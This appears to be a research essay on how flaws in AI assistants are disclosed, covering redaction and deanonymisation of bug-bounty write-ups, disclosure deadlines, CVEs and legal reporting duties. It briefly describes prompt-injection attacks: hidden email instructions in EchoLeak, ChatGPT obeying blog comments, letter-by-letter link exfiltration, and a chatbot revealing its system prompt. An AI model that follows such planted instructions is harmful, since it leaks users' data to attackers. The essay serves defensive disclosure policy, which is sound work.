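- The company is an online pharmacy, which fits one programme in ten. That leaves 110.
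- Its assistant uses a particular supplier's model, which fits one in five. That leaves 22.
- The assistant can issue refunds, which fits one in ten. That leaves about two.

Multiplying 1,100 × 1/10 × 1/5 × 1/10 gives 2.2, or about two companies. An attacker can easily try the attack on both without knowing which is the right one, but a journalist needs to know and might accuse the wrong company.

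The calculation assumes that the clues are independent. If four in five online pharmacies use that supplier, perhaps because it offers a contract that suits health data, the second clue removes only 22 of the 110 and about nine remain at the end. Vaguer wording also leaves more possible programmes. If the write-up says "retailer" instead of "online pharmacy", and half of all programmes belong to retailers, about 11 remain.

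To identify the affected company, a reader also needs a list of candidates. Outsiders can't easily list private programmes, though they could start with companies that have a chat assistant on their website. Other invited researchers have an advantage because they know which programmes have invited them. If the affected company is missing from the list, the reader can only match the clues to companies that weren't affected.

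Researchers have known for decades that a few facts can identify a person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) cites an estimate that the combination of postcode, date of birth and gender is unique for 87% of Americans. It also cites a study of mobile phone data in which four places and times were enough to single out 95% of people.

### Leaks from HackerOne itself

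Careful wording cannot hide a company's identity if the bounty platform reveals it. *Top reports from HackerOne program at HackerOne*, a list on GitHub, gives the titles and payouts of hundreds of reports from HackerOne's bounty for flaws in its own website. Many of the reports concern information that HackerOne had promised to hide.

Some of these flaws revealed which companies had private programmes. HackerOne lets people create test programmes, so the name of a non-public programme doesn't show by itself that the company has one. *Ability to identify actual private from sandboxed programs* (Vulners, 2024) describes a way to tell real private programmes from tests. One download link worked for anyone if the programme was a test but was blocked if it was real, so someone could go through a list of company names and see which links were blocked. *Hackers can reveal the names of private programs*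 (haxta4ok00, 2021) describes an earlier case in which the options for setting a report's severity revealed the same information. *Disclosure of the name of a program that has a private part* (Vulners) traced a leak to a label in published reports that showed whether the company had paid for retesting.

HackerOne has treated leaks that reveal a private programme's existence as fairly minor. According to a copy of its bounty policy from April 2020 on the website FireBounty, it lowered their normal severity from medium to low and excluded reports that revealed private programmes through one type of company login. It paid $3,000 for a report that a mismatch in the number of reports on a researcher's profile could reveal a private programme, and $500 for several others.

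Other flaws exposed text that an owner had redacted. In 2017 inhibitor181 reported a leak through Hackbot, HackerOne's automated assistant for handling reports (unrelated to the hacking agents that HackerOne calls hackbots), in *Reading redacted data via hackbot's answers*. Hackbot still had access to text that was hidden on the page. Divino wrote in *HackerOne redacted usernames disclosure in "Export as .pdf" feature* that an attacker could guess at the hidden text repeatedly and use Hackbot's responses to check each guess. HackerOne paid $1,500.

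HackerOne's search engine had the same problem, since it returned results for words in the hidden parts of limited-disclosure reports. *Report redaction doesn't apply to report title update activities* (b21cbe5e1e1a9be6a2b9da3, 2017) found that redaction missed the record of title changes, so an owner who renamed a report to remove a company's name could have left the old title visible.

Exported reports have also exposed names. In July 2023 Divino tried a new option to redact all usernames from a PDF copy of a report. The PDF looked garbled, but the names were still in it. HackerOne removed the option within a week and paid $500. It rated the flaw as low severity because it considered the names to have little value. Divino disagreed, arguing that anything a user chooses to redact is private. In August the same researcher, writing as japz (2023), reported in *Names not completely redacted*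 that a PDF option with different wording also left names in.

More recently, HackerOne paid $25,000 for a critical flaw in the machine-readable version of published reports. According to HackerOne's *We're Running Hai Insight Agent on Our Own Bug Bounty Program*, a routine software upgrade had changed how the site prepared this version, which could then include users' private data.

Staff mistakes can also expose private reports. A HackerOne analyst once sent a researcher the analyst's own session cookie, a code that keeps a user logged in. According to ITPro's *HackerOne bug bounty platform breached by its own user*, the researcher could then open companies' private reports and received $20,000 for reporting the mistake. In TechTarget's *Session cookie mishap exposed HackerOne private reports*, HackerOne said that the mistake affected less than 5% of programmes and that it removed the risk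 within two hours.

This record is long partly because HackerOne, to its credit, promised in its 2020 policy to publish every valid flaw in its own site after fixing it. Platforms that publish less may have leaked just as much. The reports show that a platform keeps copies of the hidden text in many places and that each new feature can expose it again, but they don't show that anyone used these flaws to identify a company in a redacted write-up. One such feature is HackerOne's current AI assistant, Hai. HackerOne includes Hai in its bug bounty and invites researchers to test whether it reveals one organisation's data to another, which is sensible after what happened with Hackbot.

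### Language models that identify people and companies

Until recently, a short anonymous account was fairly safe because few people would spend hours working out whom it described. Language models have made this work much easier.

Lermen and colleagues tested whether an AI agent with web search could identify 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their real identities. They removed the obvious identifiers and gave the agent a summary of each user's posts. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67%), and about 90% of the names it offered were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these users were easier to find than most, because people who link to their real identities may not be trying to hide.

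A second test is closer to a redacted bug report. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some details to protect them. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 interviews in which the scientists discussed past research. As far as the team could tell from checking the matches by hand, the agent identified nine people correctly and two wrongly, and it gave no name for the other 22. A description of an unusual project can be enough to find the published paper, and a description of an unusual flaw might lead to a product announcement or a conference talk.

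Agents that can link pseudonymous write-ups to their authors pose a risk to those researchers and to the companies they write about. If an agent links an anonymous write-up to a researcher whose public profile thanks a company, readers have a strong clue that the write-up is about that company.

Companies are also hard to disguise. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini et al., 2026) tested several AI models on 400 sets of news about large American companies, with names, people, dates and share price movements masked. The models had to pick the right company from four of similar size in the same industry. Commercial models succeeded in 62% to 74% of cases, compared with 28% for a guess based only on how often each company appears in the news. A smaller open model managed 32%.

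Choosing among four famous companies is much easier than finding one among 1,100, and the commercial models' training data may have included some of the news. Although a confidential bug will not be in a model's training data, the company's products and its assistant's name may well be. A few clues can produce a shortlist of two, as in the earlier example, and a model that does well with shortlists could then make a good guess.

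### What anonymity costs

Hiding the name of an affected business mainly harms its customers. Someone who reads that "an online pharmacy" leaked prescriptions can't tell whether their own was among them, so they can't change pharmacy, complain or watch for fraud. An anonymous write-up doesn't replace telling affected customers directly, even if the owner has no legal duty to tell them. Similarly, if the write-up hides the supplier, businesses that rent the same proxy or model can't tell whether the flaw affects them.

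Anonymity also spreads suspicion to uninvolved companies. If readers narrow the story down to two pharmacies, the one without the flaw suffers as much as the other and can't easily clear its name, because nobody has formally accused it.

The third drawback is that readers can't check the claim. A named company can confirm a report, deny it or point out what the researcher left out. If the company isn't named, readers have to trust the researcher, who may have a product to sell or may have misunderstood the system.

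Redaction can also make a true account harder to interpret. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a language model estimate the likelihood of a credit downgrade from companies' conference calls. They used calls from after the model's training data ended, so that it could not remember the outcome. Its estimates were better from the original text than from a version without names and numbers. Just over 40% of the loss arose because redaction removed the evidence or led the model to a different passage. The rest arose because the model read the same passage differently without its context.

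Wu and colleagues studied models and finance, but the reason also applies to people reading bug reports. "An assistant revealed ten customer records" is much more alarming if the company is a pharmacy than if it sells phone cases. They also cite evidence that models can often identify the company in masked text. A badly redacted write-up may therefore leave out useful context without giving the company much protection.

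The bounty platform could make an anonymous account more credible by confirming that it holds a valid, resolved report that matches the account. With the owner's consent, the researcher could also publish a cryptographic hash of the full report, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. If the owner later allows full publication, readers can check that the researcher has not rewritten the report since. The hash proves only that the text existed when the hash was published, not that the text is true. Publishing a hash of the company's name alone would be a mistake, because anyone could hash 1,100 names and look for a match.

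If the purpose is to teach other testers, the owner may not need to publish the report. It can use the feature that Russchen announced to share the report inside the private programme, where readers already know the company's name.

### A redaction procedure

The University of Nebraska's *Can I disclose a vulnerability publicly?* gives researchers unusually specific instructions for writing about flaws in its systems. The university expects researchers to name it, so the rules mainly protect systems and users, but most of them also suit a write-up that leaves the affected party unnamed. A researcher writing about the shop's email flaw could proceed as follows.

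1. **Get written permission to publish.** The researcher asks the shop whether it agrees to an account of the flaw at all, and then whether the account may name the shop, the supplier and the researcher.

2. **List what needs protection.** The list covers each party in turn, then the attack itself. It should include nicknames, web addresses, tool names and the assistant's persona.

3. **Write a new account from a blank page.** Editing a copy of the original report is riskier, because old titles, comments and file properties can survive. The researcher describes the hostile email ("hidden text told the assistant to forward messages") and doesn't quote it.

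4. **Replace or broaden the remaining details.** Nebraska suggests placeholders for real network addresses and masks for usernames and access codes. "Pharmacy" might become "retailer", and an exact date might become a quarter of the year. The number of attempts and successes can stay, because it helps readers judge the finding and says little about the company.

5. **Leave out customers' data completely.** Nebraska forbids personal information in screenshots and demonstrations "even if redacted". A diagram or a mock-up with invented data explains the flaw just as well.

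6. **Try to identify the company from the draft.** The best person to do this is someone at the shop who did not work on the case. They can count how many companies fit each clue, and ask a language model for its best guess. The model should run on the shop's own computers or under a contract that keeps the text confidential. If only a few companies fit, the researcher goes back to the previous steps.

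7. **Check the finished file.** A black rectangle drawn over text in a PDF may leave the text underneath. The researcher can copy everything out of the file, search it for each item on the list, and inspect the file's properties for names. If the account will appear on a platform, the shop should also check the summary, the title history and any version that readers can download.

8. **Send the final version for approval.** Nebraska asks for up to 10 business days to review a draft. The shop may need longer if it has to consult its supplier. Any later change to the text, including a new headline, needs another look.

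9. **Agree on what to do if the name gets out.** The shop needs a contact who can take the account down quickly and a short statement ready for customers. GitLab's *Handling unintended vulnerability disclosures* tells staff who have leaked something by accident to ask first whether an attacker could build a working attack from it. If so, they alert the company's security incident team at once. For the shop, the fastest protection might be to switch off the assistant's access to email until its engineers have checked the fix again.

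## When a finding is published and what is said

In a private programme, the owner normally decides when a researcher may publish, except where HackerOne's 30-day and 180-day rules apply. Teams that look for flaws outside bounty programmes usually set the publication date themselves, before anyone knows how long the repair will take. Their deadlines show how quickly vendors can work and give an owner and a researcher a starting point for negotiating a date, but they don't bind the owner of a private programme.

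### Three deadlines

Project Zero, a Google team that searches widely used software for flaws, now publishes each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has a fix. Silvanovich announced this in *Policy and Disclosure* (2026). The period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows 45 days. The Zero Day Initiative, which belongs to the security business TrendAI, buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors. Its *Disclosure Policy* allows 120 days.

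| | Project Zero | CERT/CC | Zero Day Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal period | 90 days from the report | 45 days from the report | 120 days, if the vendor replies |
| If the vendor never replies | No change | No change | It may publish 15 business days after first contact |
| Reasons to publish sooner | Attacks under way, details already public, or a request from the vendor | Attacks under way, or an especially serious threat | A faulty earlier patch, which cuts the period to 30, 60 or 90 days |
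| Reasons to wait longer | Rare exceptions | Repairs that need hard changes, such as a new technical standard | Rare exceptions |
| If there is no fix at the deadline | Full details | Publication anyway | A limited advisory with protective steps, unless the vendor has a reasonable explanation |

Project Zero and CERT/CC can start their disclosure countdowns without the vendor's help. CERT/CC's documents are slightly inconsistent about when its 45 days begin. In its guide for reporters, they run from CERT/CC's first attempt to contact the vendor, which may come some days after the researcher's report.

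Project Zero no longer changes a flaw's publication date when the vendor fixes it. Under its *90+30 policy*, which applied until November, a flaw fixed on day 47 became public on day 77, and one fixed on day 83 became public on day 113. Both would now become public on day 90. The old rule required the team and the vendor to agree on whether each flaw was fixed, which often took several exchanges. Silvanovich writes that the team no longer has time for this because it now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. The team will still record whether a fix exists.

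The Zero Day Initiative shows that a bounty programme can pay researchers for their reports and still publish them. It promises to disclose a flaw even if the vendor doesn't want to deal with it. However, the initiative risks less by annoying vendors than a bounty platform does, because vendors don't pay it for this service.

Rejected reports are also handled differently outside the platforms. Under its earlier rules, Project Zero published the technical details as soon as a vendor refused to fix a flaw, reasoning that the vendor was treating it as an ordinary bug. Project Zero said vendors then assessed its reports more carefully. On HackerOne, a rejected report stays confidential, so the owner loses nothing by rejecting it too quickly.

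There is fairly good evidence that disclosure deadlines speed up repairs. Project Zero's researchers had previously let vendors choose the disclosure date for over a decade, and many fixes took more than six months. By July 2025, Project Zero had reported 2,131 flaws under a 90-day deadline, and vendors had fixed 95.5% of them before the details were published. Vendors may give a famous Google team priority over other researchers, so an individual may not get the same result.

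*SoK* (2026), a review of AI's role in finding software flaws, examined 1,417 of the Zero Day Initiative's advisories. For flaws that vendors fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. That is just under the 120-day limit, which suggests that many vendors use most of the time they get. But it doesn't show that they could all fix flaws within 30 days. Even Google's Chrome team, which is unusually fast, took a median of 36 to 45 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders in 2026.

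Google also misses some of the deadlines set by its own Project Zero team. On 3 November 2026, the team's *Reporting Transparency* page listed six unfixed flaws that were past their 90-day deadline, five of them in Google's Android or Pixel products.

### Deadlines for a hosted assistant

Users of a hosted AI service don't have to install anything, so there is little reason to delay publication after a fix. Project Zero's old policy allowed 30 days for people to install a patch. When the online shop repairs its assistant on its own server, every customer gets the repair at once. The shop may still want a week or two to retest the flaw, search its logs and contact customers, but waiting another month would not protect anyone.

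Silvanovich argues that attackers can now use language models to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. An unannounced repair to a hosted application doesn't reveal the flaw in the same way, because nobody outside the shop can compare the old and new code on its server.

However, outsiders can't inspect the repair either. Silvanovich notes that it has always been hard to decide whether a flaw is fixed when the vendor doesn't ship the code to users. Language models make this harder because their answers vary. The shop might also repair its website before its phone app, or its supplier might send some requests to an older model. When the shop announces a fix, it should therefore give the date, the affected routes and its test results.

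The most difficult case is a weakness that the owner can reduce but not eliminate, because a strict deadline would make a working attack public. Project Zero has argued that publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers little, because its reports usually cover one part of a longer attack and the rest takes skill and money. This argument is much weaker for prompt injection, because the hostile text may be the entire attack and anyone who can send an email can use it.

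Unlike a phone manufacturer, however, the shop can switch off the assistant's access to email in minutes. A deadline would therefore be useful, because the shop would have to either remove the risky feature or tell customers what could go wrong. Without one, it could keep the feature running and not tell customers about the flaw.

Existing policies leave some room for such cases. CERT/CC grants more time for changes to standards, and Anthropic negotiates a timetable for flaws that can't be fixed quickly. But more time is of limited use if no complete repair is coming. The owner and the researcher could instead agree on separate dates for separate details. For a report that reached the shop on 7 December 2026, the plan might be:

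- **By 21 January 2027 (45 days):** a short public notice that hidden text in an email can make the assistant forward other messages, with instructions for disconnecting a mailbox.
- **By 7 March 2027 (90 days):** a description of the method, the repair, and the success rates before and after it.
- **No fixed date:** the hostile text itself, which the researcher publishes only if tests show that it no longer works on this assistant or on others built on the same model.

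A notice can be useful even without technical details. Within a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero has published only the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the disclosure deadline. A shop could publish the same information about a flaw in its AI assistant without helping attackers much. The researcher couldn't publish it alone, because a private programme's terms usually make even the programme's existence confidential.

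### When a hosted flaw gets a CVE

A CVE record gives a flaw a public number, a description and a list of affected products. Many large software companies can issue numbers for flaws in their own products. For a long time, the scheme focused on software that customers install, because its main purpose was to tell them what to patch. Under its current rules, an issuer can't refuse a number just because a product runs in the cloud or uses AI, and the rules include a label for flaws in online-only services.

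The company that runs the service still has considerable discretion over what it discloses. Microsoft announced in June 2024 that it would assign CVE numbers to critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers didn't need to act, and Google Cloud adopted a similar policy that November. Whether the public hears about a flaw can therefore depend on its severity. A flaw like the one in the shop's email assistant would be rated Important, not Critical, under Microsoft's table for AI flaws, so it could go without a CVE number even if it leaked a whole inbox.

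A researcher whose request for a CVE number fails can take the case to CERT/CC. CERT/CC prefers companies to assign numbers to flaws in their own products, but it will assign them itself in cases it coordinates if no affected company can issue numbers, or if one declines to. A participant in a private programme would need the programme owner's permission to take a case to CERT/CC.

A shared identifying number is more useful for some AI flaws than for others. If a gateway company's endpoint accepts requests from strangers, hundreds of its customers may have to check their bills, and the number helps them find the same information. A shop whose assistant refunds the wrong people can tell its own customers directly. A model's general tendency to obey hidden instructions is hard to record under this system, because there may never be a fixed version to list.

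An advisory is a notice about a flaw, and it doesn't need a CVE. For a hosted assistant it should cover:

- when the flaw appeared and when the company fixed or reduced it
- which feature had the flaw and what data an attacker could have reached
- whether the company's logs go back far enough to show misuse, and whether they do show any
- what customers need to do, even if the answer is nothing.

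### What a silent fix hides

The dates when a flaw could be exploited are probably the most valuable part of an advisory. A business that connected its email to an assistant in March needs to know if strangers could have read that email until June. The fix prevents further leaks, but only the business can judge how much harm the leaked messages might do, and it won't investigate unless it knows about the exposure.

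If a company fixes a flaw and nobody publishes it, other companies also lose a warning. In 2025, Tenable found that an attacker could get data out of ChatGPT one letter at a time by preparing a separate link for each letter. Ayush Paul's attack on Claude, which Willison described the following year, also used links for individual letters. The two attacks got past different protections, and Paul may not have known of Tenable's work. Even so, engineers at any company whose assistant opens links could have read Tenable's account and tested for the same trick, instead of having to think of it themselves.

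Silent fixes do the most damage when part of the product runs on customers' computers. Developers often keep old versions of AI coding tools for months, and they have little reason to install an update if they don't know it fixes a security flaw. The Next Web reported that Anthropic, GitHub and Google paid Aonan Guan for reporting attacks on their AI coding tools and then kept quiet about them.

There are reasonable arguments for saying nothing about minor changes, but they don't apply to a flaw that could have exposed somebody else's data. Suppliers adjust their models constantly, and an advisory for every blocked phrase would make the important ones hard to find. Security teams already have more CVEs than they can read, and many would not welcome records that require no action. Publishing a paragraph about a flaw that could have exposed data takes little effort, though it may hurt the company's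 reputation.

### Four cases compared

In January 2025 the security company Aim Security told Microsoft about **EchoLeak**, a flaw in the workplace assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot might later send out internal data when the employee asked it a question. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May. In June it published a record of the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, and Aim published a detailed account. Customers had nothing to install, and Microsoft said it knew of none who had been harmed. This is the best model of the four because the public got an identifier, a severity grade and an explanation after the fix. However, publication came five months after the report, which is longer than any of the three standard deadlines.

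The security company Tenable published *HackedGPT* on 5 November 2025, describing seven flaws and attack techniques affecting ChatGPT. In one of them, ChatGPT followed instructions hidden in a blog's comments when a user asked it to summarise the blog. Tenable reported everything to OpenAI and worked with it to fix some of the flaws. But Tenable wrote that several of the attacks still worked on GPT-5, then the latest model.

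Tenable expected no systematic fix for prompt injection in the near future and urged AI companies to make sure their other protections work. If that forecast is right, a researcher who waits for a perfect fix may never publish. But Tenable's article also explains how the parts of each attack fit together, which is harder to justify while several of the attacks still work. The article doesn't say when OpenAI received the reports, so readers can't tell how long the company had to respond before publication.

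In June 2025, the testing company Pen Test Partners emailed a report of flaws in Eurostar's chatbot to the train operator's disclosure programme. The chatbot revealed its system prompt, and its answers could include code that ran in the user's browser. The testers got no reply and tried again. They eventually learned that Eurostar had moved its programme to a new system and had no record of the report. When they pressed the company through LinkedIn, an executive suggested that some people might call their approach blackmail. They published their findings in December, after Eurostar had repaired at least some of the flaws.

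The chatbot flaws were fairly minor, and the testers did not claim to have seen other customers' data. The account is more useful for showing how the reporting process failed. A confidentiality agreement would probably have kept that failure from the public, although describing it gives attackers nothing they could use.

Bugcrowd lists Uzonyi's report to OpenAI (2026) as disclosed, but the page includes a notice that OpenAI had not approved publication and had authorised only the statement that he "successfully submitted a bug bounty report and received an award." Bugcrowd normally requires the owner's explicit permission, so OpenAI may have approved the page after the notice was written. Someone may also have published the text by mistake. Until OpenAI or Bugcrowd clarifies this, others should not repeat the technical account. Bugcrowd could prevent such confusion by showing who approved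 a disclosure, when, and for which version of the text.

| | Reported | Published | State of the fix at publication | Payment | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | June 2025 | Complete, according to Microsoft | None announced | Yes |
| ChatGPT (Tenable) | Not stated | November 2025 | Partial | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Eurostar | June 2025 | December 2025 | At least partial | None mentioned | None mentioned |
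| OpenAI (Uzonyi) | Left out | Status unclear | Left out | An award | Left out |

A fix can come before or after publication. Microsoft had finished its repair before anyone published, but someone published before OpenAI had finished its repair. Four cases are too few to show what usually happens, and three of them are well known because the finders published.

### Whether AI makes embargoes pointless

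An embargo works only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. In 2026 several developers of ordinary software argued that this is no longer a safe assumption, because many people now search the same code with the same AI models.

Stanley (2026), who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, posted *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* to an open-source security mailing list in April. Stanley was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw that a researcher had found with a language model. In a second message, Stanley gave practical reasons for handling such reports in public from the start. The volume of private reports was causing accidental leaks, developers were pasting secret reports into public AI services for help with fixes, and an open report would let more people help.

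The developers of Linux, the open-source operating system, went further, and the project's rules now treat bugs that AI detects as public. Linux's creator called such bugs "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* quotes the reason given in the new documentation, that these findings "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers". Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, pointed out on the same mailing list that developers of several DNS servers, which translate web addresses, seem to agree.

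Google and Anthropic have kept the embargo but shortened it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) covers flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software. From January 2027, Anthropic will give vendors 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest, instead of 90. It says it is seeing more cases in which someone else finds the same flaw.

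Two experiments give some idea of how easily AI models can rediscover known flaws. In May, *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) had three models look for six known flaws, with three attempts at each. GPT-5.5 found the right flaw in five of its 18 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 in one and Kimi K2 in none. In July, *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten models on 95 flaws that AI had already discovered. Together they found 84. The best single model found 65 in four passes, and three inexpensive models found 70 between them for $66.

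The *HoF-Bench* result probably overstates the danger for flaws in general. AI had already found every flaw in the sample before, so the sample leaves out flaws that are hard for AI to find. The two experiments also used different flaws and models, so the higher score in July doesn't show two months of progress.

To calculate what a shorter embargo can achieve, suppose there is a constant chance every 30 days that somebody else finds a secret flaw.

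| Chance of rediscovery per 30 days | Within 30 days | Within 45 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 15% | 27% |
| 40% | 40% | 54% | 78% |

At the higher rate, a flaw will probably not stay secret for 90 days. But the second person to find it may be another honest researcher, and publication reveals it to everyone, including attackers who would never have found it. Early publication therefore makes sense if it speeds up the repair or lets users protect themselves, but not merely because somebody else may already know.

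Stanley also passed on objections from colleagues. AI services are slow and expensive, so anyone can find the same flaw only in the sense that anyone with enough time and money can find any flaw. Information that developers type into a public service takes about six months to reach a new model, which is longer than the projects' 90-day limit. Stanley decided to keep using embargoes for now, but only where necessary. Writing for the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) likewise argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that AI's speed doesn't remove the need for a process that depends on people and trust. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's plan for flaws found by AI lets the software's maintainers decide who learns of them first.

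So far, attackers don't seem to have sped up as much as the argument predicts. *SoK* found that the time between a flaw's disclosure and the first known attack had not noticeably shortened. It relied on the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws, which includes a flaw only when there is reliable evidence of an attack, so undetected attacks would be missing.

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects, according to its disclosure dashboard. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the reports (71%) but patched only 629 of the flaws (12%). The projects and other authorities had issued 733 identifiers for the flaws, and some maintainers had released a fix without an advisory.

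Many of these reports may have been too recent for anyone to have finished a patch, and some may be false, since 3,225 of them went to maintainers without an outside check. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that three of the totals were lower in November than in October, mainly because many findings turned out to be duplicates of Anthropic's own. Still, a gap this large suggests that shorter deadlines will make more unfixed flaws public unless maintainers get more help. Anthropic says it will keep sending a suggested patch or other protection where it can.

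Only part of this debate applies to hosted AI applications. Outsiders can't scan the shop's server code with a language model or contribute a fix if the shop publishes early, so one of the best reasons for the Linux rule doesn't apply. Parallel discovery is still likely for prompt injection, because anyone can type into the chat window and the same wording often works on several products. Anthropic refused to pay Paul because its staff had already found his flaw. A prompt injection might therefore stay secret no longer than a flaw in open-source code, although neither experiment tested this.

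Anthropic expects other companies to accept publication within 30 or 45 days, yet its own bounty for biological and chemical jailbreaks forbids participants from disclosing them without consent, even after they are resolved. The prompts must stay secret because the material is dangerous, but that doesn't explain why the dates must too. Anthropic's dashboard already offers a solution by publishing a cryptographic hash of each finding before the details come out. AI companies could keep a similar record of the flaws that outsiders report in their own assistants, listing when each flaw was reported, how severe it was and when it was fixed.

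### Legal duties to report

A confidentiality agreement with a researcher doesn't cancel an owner's duties to the authorities. The most important new duties come from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting rules began to apply on 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other protective measure. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. Severe security incidents have similar deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

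A bounty report alone doesn't trigger these duties. The Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability without the system owner's permission, and a researcher who tests in good faith is not malicious. But when the shop searches its logs after a report, it may find that an attacker had already exploited the flaw. The 24 hours would then start, regardless of when the researcher and the shop had planned to announce it.

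Whether the Act covers an AI application depends mainly on how customers receive it. The Act applies to hardware and software products, together with any remote processing that the manufacturer designed and the product needs for one of its functions.

| AI application | Does the reporting duty apply? |
|---|---|
| A coding agent that customers install | Yes, if the company supplies it commercially |
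| A shop's phone app with an assistant that runs on the shop's server | Probably, and the server counts as part of the product |
| An assistant that exists only on a website | Normally not |
| A model that the shop rents for its app | Unclear, but probably not as part of the shop's product, because the supplier designed it for many customers |

Two shops with the same assistant and the same flaw could have different duties because only one offers an app. The definition of a vulnerability is less of an obstacle. It covers any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which is broad enough to include a prompt injection that steals email, but a jailbreak that produces a rude poem would be much harder to fit under it.

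From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will also need a coordinated disclosure policy. They will have to report flaws in a component to whoever makes or maintains it. Once an update is available, they will have to publish information about the vulnerabilities it fixes, though they may delay this for good reason. These rules would limit silent fixes in products that the Act covers. They might also require a company that builds an open model into its app to report flaws in the model to the model's developer. It is less clear whether a rented model on someone else's server counts as a component.

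None of this gives the researcher a right to publish. The Act allows anyone to report a vulnerability voluntarily to a national response team or to ENISA, but it doesn't expressly release people from a confidentiality agreement. HackerOne's exception for legal rights to report to specific agencies may help, but a researcher who wants to rely on it should get legal advice first, because a voluntary report is easier to challenge than a compulsory one.

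Other laws concern incidents more than flaws. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires cloud providers and online marketplaces, among others, to report significant incidents. A shop that sells only its own goods is not an online marketplace. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, such as those that cause death or serious damage to health. A prompt injection that a researcher reports before it harms anyone would fall under neither rule. The United States has no general law that requires companies to report vulnerabilities in their products.

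Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them, even if no attacker has used them. Researchers there generally may not publish a vulnerability before the maker has a fix, and they may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the maker. A researcher in China who found a flaw in a foreign company's AI product could report it to that company, but might break the law by sending the same report to CERT/CC.
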